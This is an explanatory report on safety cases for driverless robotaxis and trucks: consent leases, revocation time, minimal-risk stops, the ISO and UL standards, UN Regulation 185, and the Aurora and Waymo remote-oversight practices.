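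The table splits the claim into five parts for a robotaxi that drives at up to 30 mph. The robotaxi has the 300-millisecond lease from the earlier example and at most 60 seconds to find a stopping place.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the car registers every withdrawal within 0.75 seconds, even with no network | Tests that cut the link or send a stop order at random moments | The workstation goes on renewing the lease after the supervisor has left |
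| Timing: the car is stationary within 65 seconds of the decision, or within five if an order to stop in the lane arrives | Timed stops at different speeds and loads, judged by the slowest | A road more slippery than any in the tests |
| Independence: a separate monitor enforces these limits even if the driving software is wrong or has crashed | An analysis of shared parts, and tests in which engineers crash the main computer | The monitor and the main computer use the same power supply or map |
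| Stopping place: the car stops where the remaining risk is acceptable | A review of every street in the service area | The car picks the best place it can still reach, and that place is bad |
| Recovery: the car stays still until a person releases it, and staff reach it within 30 minutes | Response records and unannounced drills | Hundreds of cars stop at once |

For detection, suppose engineers cut the link 3,000 times and the car reacts in time every time. They can then be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about one in 1,000, because at any higher rate p, the chance of such a run, (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, would be below 5%. In general, *n* successes without a failure support a failure rate of at most 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of one in a million this way would take three million trials. These trials can't address the defeater in the table, because the link still works when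 a workstation keeps renewing the lease with no one sitting at it. Addressing that defeater takes other evidence, such as tests of the slower lease that the supervisor has to renew by hand.

The five-second limit assumes firm braking, which stops the car from 30 mph in 2.7 seconds. On packed snow, a car might decelerate at only 2 metres per second squared and need 6.7 seconds for the braking alone. The manufacturer can exclude snow from the operational design domain, but it must then also claim that the car can detect snow. Alternatively, it can limit the car to about 18 mph in such conditions, so that five seconds is enough.

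It is easy to overstate how independent a monitor is from the driving software it checks. Suppose the software fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the two are unrelated, both fail together 0.1 times per million hours. If 5% of the software's failures also disable the monitor, the figure is about 5 per million hours, fifty times as high. Improving the monitor would hardly lower that figure, because nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. The problem grows when one AI model does everything from perception to decision, and a minimal-risk stop that relies on that model can't count as independent of it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns about such "end-to-end" systems with the UN's working group in October 2026, including limited insight into their decisions and the difficulty of reproducing them.

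A safety case needs local evidence about stopping places. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, points out that parts of a safety case depend on the deployment site, for example a review of hazardous stretches of the route. A general description such as "urban roads up to 30 mph" doesn't show that one of those roads has a fire station, where a stopped vehicle could block fire engines.

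The defeater in that row comes from an ambiguity in the term "minimal risk condition". Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates the *attainable* condition, the best the vehicle can reach given the state of its driving system, from the *expected* one, which it should reach given only the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. A car whose driving system can no longer change lanes may stop in the fast lane. It has then reached its attainable condition, but not the expected one if a working driving system could have reached the shoulder. If the manufacturer claims only that the car will reach its attainable condition, the claim becomes easier to satisfy as the driving system gets worse.

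The San Francisco power cut is the obvious defeater for a claim about recovery, because response times from ordinary days don't show how quickly staff can fetch dozens of cars from junctions without power in one night.

A manufacturer that finds a defeater can change the design, gather more evidence or narrow the claim. Some doubt about each sub-claim will remain, and these doubts add up. If reviewers are 99% sure of each of the five sub-claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 5%.

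### What the standards ask about people

ISO 26262 is the main standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and *controllability*, which is the chance that the driver or others involved can prevent the harm. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. When a hazard could be fatal and the situation is an everyday one, the level depends only on controllability.

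| Controllability | Share of people who would avoid harm | Level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | ASIL B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | ASIL C |
| C3, difficult or impossible to control | Less than 90% | ASIL D |

This gives manufacturers a strong incentive to count on the driver. The usual target for random hardware faults is fewer than 10 dangerous faults per billion hours at ASIL D, and fewer than 100 at ASIL B or C. Nobody can take the wheel in an empty robotaxi, so most such hazards are C3 unless other road users can reliably get out of the way.

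Even an attentive driver may not justify a rating better than C3. In the test-track study by Victor and colleagues, 72% of the supervising drivers avoided the obstacle, which would be C3 for this particular failure. A better rating also requires a larger sample than many studies provide. To show 90% controllability with 95% confidence, 29 out of 29 people must succeed, and to show 99% with the same confidence, 299 out of 299 must.

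ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, either from the design's limits or from misuse the manufacturer could have foreseen. A driver sleeping while using level 2 automation is a standard example. With revocable permission, a supervisor might also wedge the key down with a stapler, teenagers might stop robotaxis for fun, or a passenger might press Stop on a motorway, expecting to get out there. If the manufacturer could have predicted such misuse, forbidding it in the instructions is not an adequate answer.

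UL 4600 is a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and Koopman led its original drafting. It requires a complete safety case and includes long lists of things the developer may have overlooked, but sets no numerical pass mark. The developer can't assume that someone will catch the software's mistakes. If the safety case depends on a person, such as a remote assistant or the mechanic who cleans the sensors, the developer has to identify the task and justify expecting the person to do it.

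ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification for driving automation levels 3 and 4, brings this work together. It treats handover and minimal-risk stops as abilities that engineers have to design and test along with ordinary driving.

### When a human response may count

None of these standards forbids a manufacturer from counting on people. It has to show that the person will notice the hazard, act in time with a control that works, and do the right thing:

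share of hazards removed = P(notices) × P(acts in time, if they notice) × P(acts correctly, if in time)

If remote supervisors notice 90% of a certain kind of mistake, respond in time to 80% of those, and choose correctly in 95% of those cases, they remove 68% of the hazards and cut the risk to about a third of its original level. That is a useful reduction, but a safety case that claimed a tenfold reduction from human oversight would need a success rate of about 97% at every step.

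The percentages have to be measured on ordinary staff near the end of a shift, who don't know a test is coming and haven't seen a real emergency for weeks. They also have to be measured in the conditions where the software fails. Fog that blocks the view of the car's cameras also blocks the view of a supervisor who is watching through them, so a 90% rate from clear days doesn't apply there.

A cautious manufacturer can show that the car is safe enough even if nobody ever presses the stop button. The drawback is that the safety case then needs no evidence that the button works, so engineers can easily test it once and forget about it.

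### Whether the checks do more harm than good

A consent check can also add risk. In the earlier example of a 300-millisecond lease with randomly lost messages, each car made 0.036 needless stops an hour. If one stop in 10,000 harms someone, the added risk is:

0.036 × 1/10,000 = 0.0000036 harmful events per hour, or 3.6 per million hours

For comparison, road crashes in the United States injured about 75 people per 100 million miles in 2023. At that rate, human drivers would injure 22 or 23 people in a million hours at 30 mph, or 30 million miles. Suppose a manufacturer aims for a tenth of that, or about 2.3 injuries per million hours from all causes. If each harmful event injures one person, injuries from the lease alone would exceed the target.

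The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Case | Needless stops per hour | Stops that cause harm | Harmful events per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms lease, random losses | 0.036 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 |
| 400 ms lease, random losses | 0.00036 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 |
| 300 ms lease, losses in bursts | 45 | 1 in 10,000 | 4,500 |
| 300 ms lease, random losses, stops in a motorway lane | 0.036 | 3 in 100 | 1,080 |

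One in 10,000 matches the invented risk used earlier for a ten-minute stop on a quiet street, and three in 100 matches the one for a half-hour stop in a motorway lane. A slightly longer lease nearly eliminates the added risk, but if losses come in bursts, a 300-millisecond lease would be indefensible. A safety case for leases therefore needs measurements of gaps in the connection, not just an average loss rate.

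The leases also prevent harm. If one in 50 justified withdrawals prevents an injury, 180 of them per million hours would offset the 3.6 harmful events. However, most withdrawals would reach the car as ordinary stop orders, with or without a lease. If 99% do, the lease makes a difference only for the other 1%, and the break-even point rises to 18,000 justified withdrawals per million hours, or one per car every 56 hours. A car that needed stopping that often shouldn't be on the road. With the 400-millisecond lease, the break-even point falls back to 180, or about one per car every 5,600 hours.

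### What the UN adopted in June 2026

The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, Global Technical Regulation 26 has the same technical content, but each country has to write it into its own law and may let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) adds that a country that decides it can't incorporate the global regulation has to explain why in writing.

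Regulation 185 can enter into force no earlier than about 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a treaty notice of 30 July, and it becomes binding unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for this regulation.

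Both texts rely more on three requirements for manufacturers than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. It must also have a safety case for the driving system, and it must monitor its vehicles in service and report problems.

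Under the rules, some driving features need a *fallback user*, a person who must resume driving on request, and others don't. If the fallback user doesn't respond, the vehicle enters a "mitigated risk condition".

The rules for handing control back to a user who asks for it are still under discussion. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They worry that readers could take the present text to mean that the system must begin a handover whenever the user asks. For features without a fallback user, they would allow a handover only if the system judges the person available to drive. If a person asks for control but isn't properly engaged when the time allowed runs out, the system could resume driving as before.

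Refusing to hand over control is sensible when a drowsy person wants to drive. But if someone asks for control because the car is doing something alarming, the car would carry on after refusing. A person whose request to drive fails should at least have a separate way to stop the car.

The regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how or where. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for the vehicle to end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. Canada has since proposed requiring the system to select a suitable condition as well as try to reach it.

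Vehicles also have to avoid unreasonable disruption of traffic. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that ordinary driving doesn't count as such disruption, even if other vehicles have to adjust their speed when a car joins from a slip road or waits to turn. A row of robotaxis stopped at a junction where the traffic lights are out presumably would count, but the proposal sets no threshold in minutes or metres.

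The UN rules cover remote staff in the least detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* describes a submission that found 19 references to "remote" in the text of Regulation 185 but a definition for only one of the terms, "remote termination". A British paper explains that remote termination disables driving features until someone rescinds it, and another lists it among the reasons for entering a mitigated risk condition. Remote termination is the closest thing in the UN rules to a supervisor's withdrawal of permission, but GlobalAutoRegs' summaries mention no time limit for it. The first paper also suggests that the UN may need new requirements for how a vehicle behaves when expected remote support doesn't come.

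### A bad stop that nobody has to report

Manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. In April 2026, SAE commented on draft guidance about this requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE argued that the regulation doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or define what an unsafe place is.

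The drafting group largely accepted this. In its July revision, it removed the passages about the chosen stopping place and postponed to the next phase of work the question of what to do when that choice may have contributed to a collision with the stationary vehicle. It also added a test under which a failure includes any case where the vehicle does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's own safety case describes.

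If the safety case describes a stop in the current lane, a car that stops in its lane outside a fire station has done what it should, and this item requires no report. A serious crash with the stopped car would presumably still be reportable as a critical occurrence, but blocking a fire engine might not be.

The forum was to consider the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). California has already gone further by introducing regular reports on vehicle immobilizations in its rules of 28 April 2026, which California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) summarises. Such reports can show a city where cars get stuck, regardless of what the safety case allows.

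### What Aurora and Waymo have shown

Aurora published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora's rule that a truck must stay safe when remote staff don't answer is directly relevant to consent checks.

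This requirement is strong because engineers can test it by withholding answers to a random sample of requests, on a test track or in simulation, and seeing what the truck does. It also means the safety argument no longer depends on the network, the queue or the agent's reaction time. Taken literally, it is slightly too strict, since a truck that pulls off the freeway when it gets no answer still faces some risk there. A fair reading is that the total risk has to stay acceptable.

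The requirement covers a missing answer but not a wrong one. The Waymo car in Austin would have met it, because the car waited safely until an agent answered its question with "No". The requirement also doesn't cover a person who wants to stop a truck that hasn't asked for anything. A complete set of requirements would need one for each of these cases.

Waymo instead chose an outside audit of its remote assistance programme, which TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, carried out in 2025. An auditor can check whether the procedures for training, staffing and record-keeping are sound and whether staff follow them. The findings are useful evidence about how the organisation works, but they only weakly support claims about outcomes, such as how often a car acts on an agent's wrong answer. The agent who misjudged the school bus in January 2026 worked in the audited programme.

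### Secret evidence and self-chosen targets

Critics have two main complaints about safety cases, and both apply to human override. The first is that outsiders can't see the evidence. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts after deployment.

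In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

Manufacturers reply that a full safety case contains trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and that regulators and auditors can read it in confidence. This is a good reason to withhold the design of a monitor or the format of a stop order, but a poor one to withhold results. A company can publish how long its cars take to stop after an order, or how often they stop needlessly, without revealing how the system works.

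Critics also complain that manufacturers set their own pass marks. The UN rules require a driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard and does not presume that any approach is better than another. Consumer Reports accepts the comparison as a general idea but calls it insufficient without objective criteria. Regulators see gaps too. A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement.

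Defenders of safety cases argue that a fixed number is unlikely to suit both a campus shuttle and a freeway truck, and that manufacturers would design for the test. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the choice of a structured argument over a single pass-or-fail metric as the core of the UN framework. The defenders' position is reasonable for driving as a whole, since nobody knows how to reduce good driving to one number.

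The reply is much weaker for revocation. Engineers can measure the time from a stop order to a standstill as a single number on any car, and a regulator could set different limits for different speeds, as Germany already does for the delay in remote driving.

### Revocation time as a requirement

Revocation time is the period from a person's decision to revoke control until the vehicle reaches a safe state. No published safety case for a robotaxi or driverless truck appears to treat it as a safety requirement. Existing rules limit only parts of it, such as the five seconds after which a remotely controlled locomotive must respond to a lost signal.

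The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres per hour, and lifts the previous limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type. Testing must cover an override from outside the car. Somebody performs the override action while the car is driving itself, and afterwards the car leaves its minimal risk condition. The test is meant to show that an override is possible and has no time limit, although the approval authority sets the pass criteria and could add one. Firm braking from 30 kilometres per hour takes 1.7 seconds and seven metres, so a limit of three seconds from the override action would be easy to justify.

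For the robotaxi, a requirement could read, "On any road in the service area, in at least 999 of 1,000 trials, the car is stationary within five seconds of a supervisor's decision to stop it in its lane, and within 65 seconds of any other withdrawal." The measured time includes the supervisor's hand movement and the network delay. If the order never arrives, the trial tests the 65-second limit instead. By the calculation above, about 3,000 trials without a failure are needed to support the figure of 999 in 1,000.

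Data from the road could then show whether the claim stays true. The UN's working group is looking at safety performance indicators, some of which record outcomes such as crashes and injuries, while others record warning signs such as near misses. In research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Revocation time would be a simple indicator to add, since each car can log when an order arrived and when its wheels stopped.

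The United States has an opening for such a requirement because NHTSA is rewriting its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight" among the possible chapters. NHTSA is taking comments until 31 July 2027.
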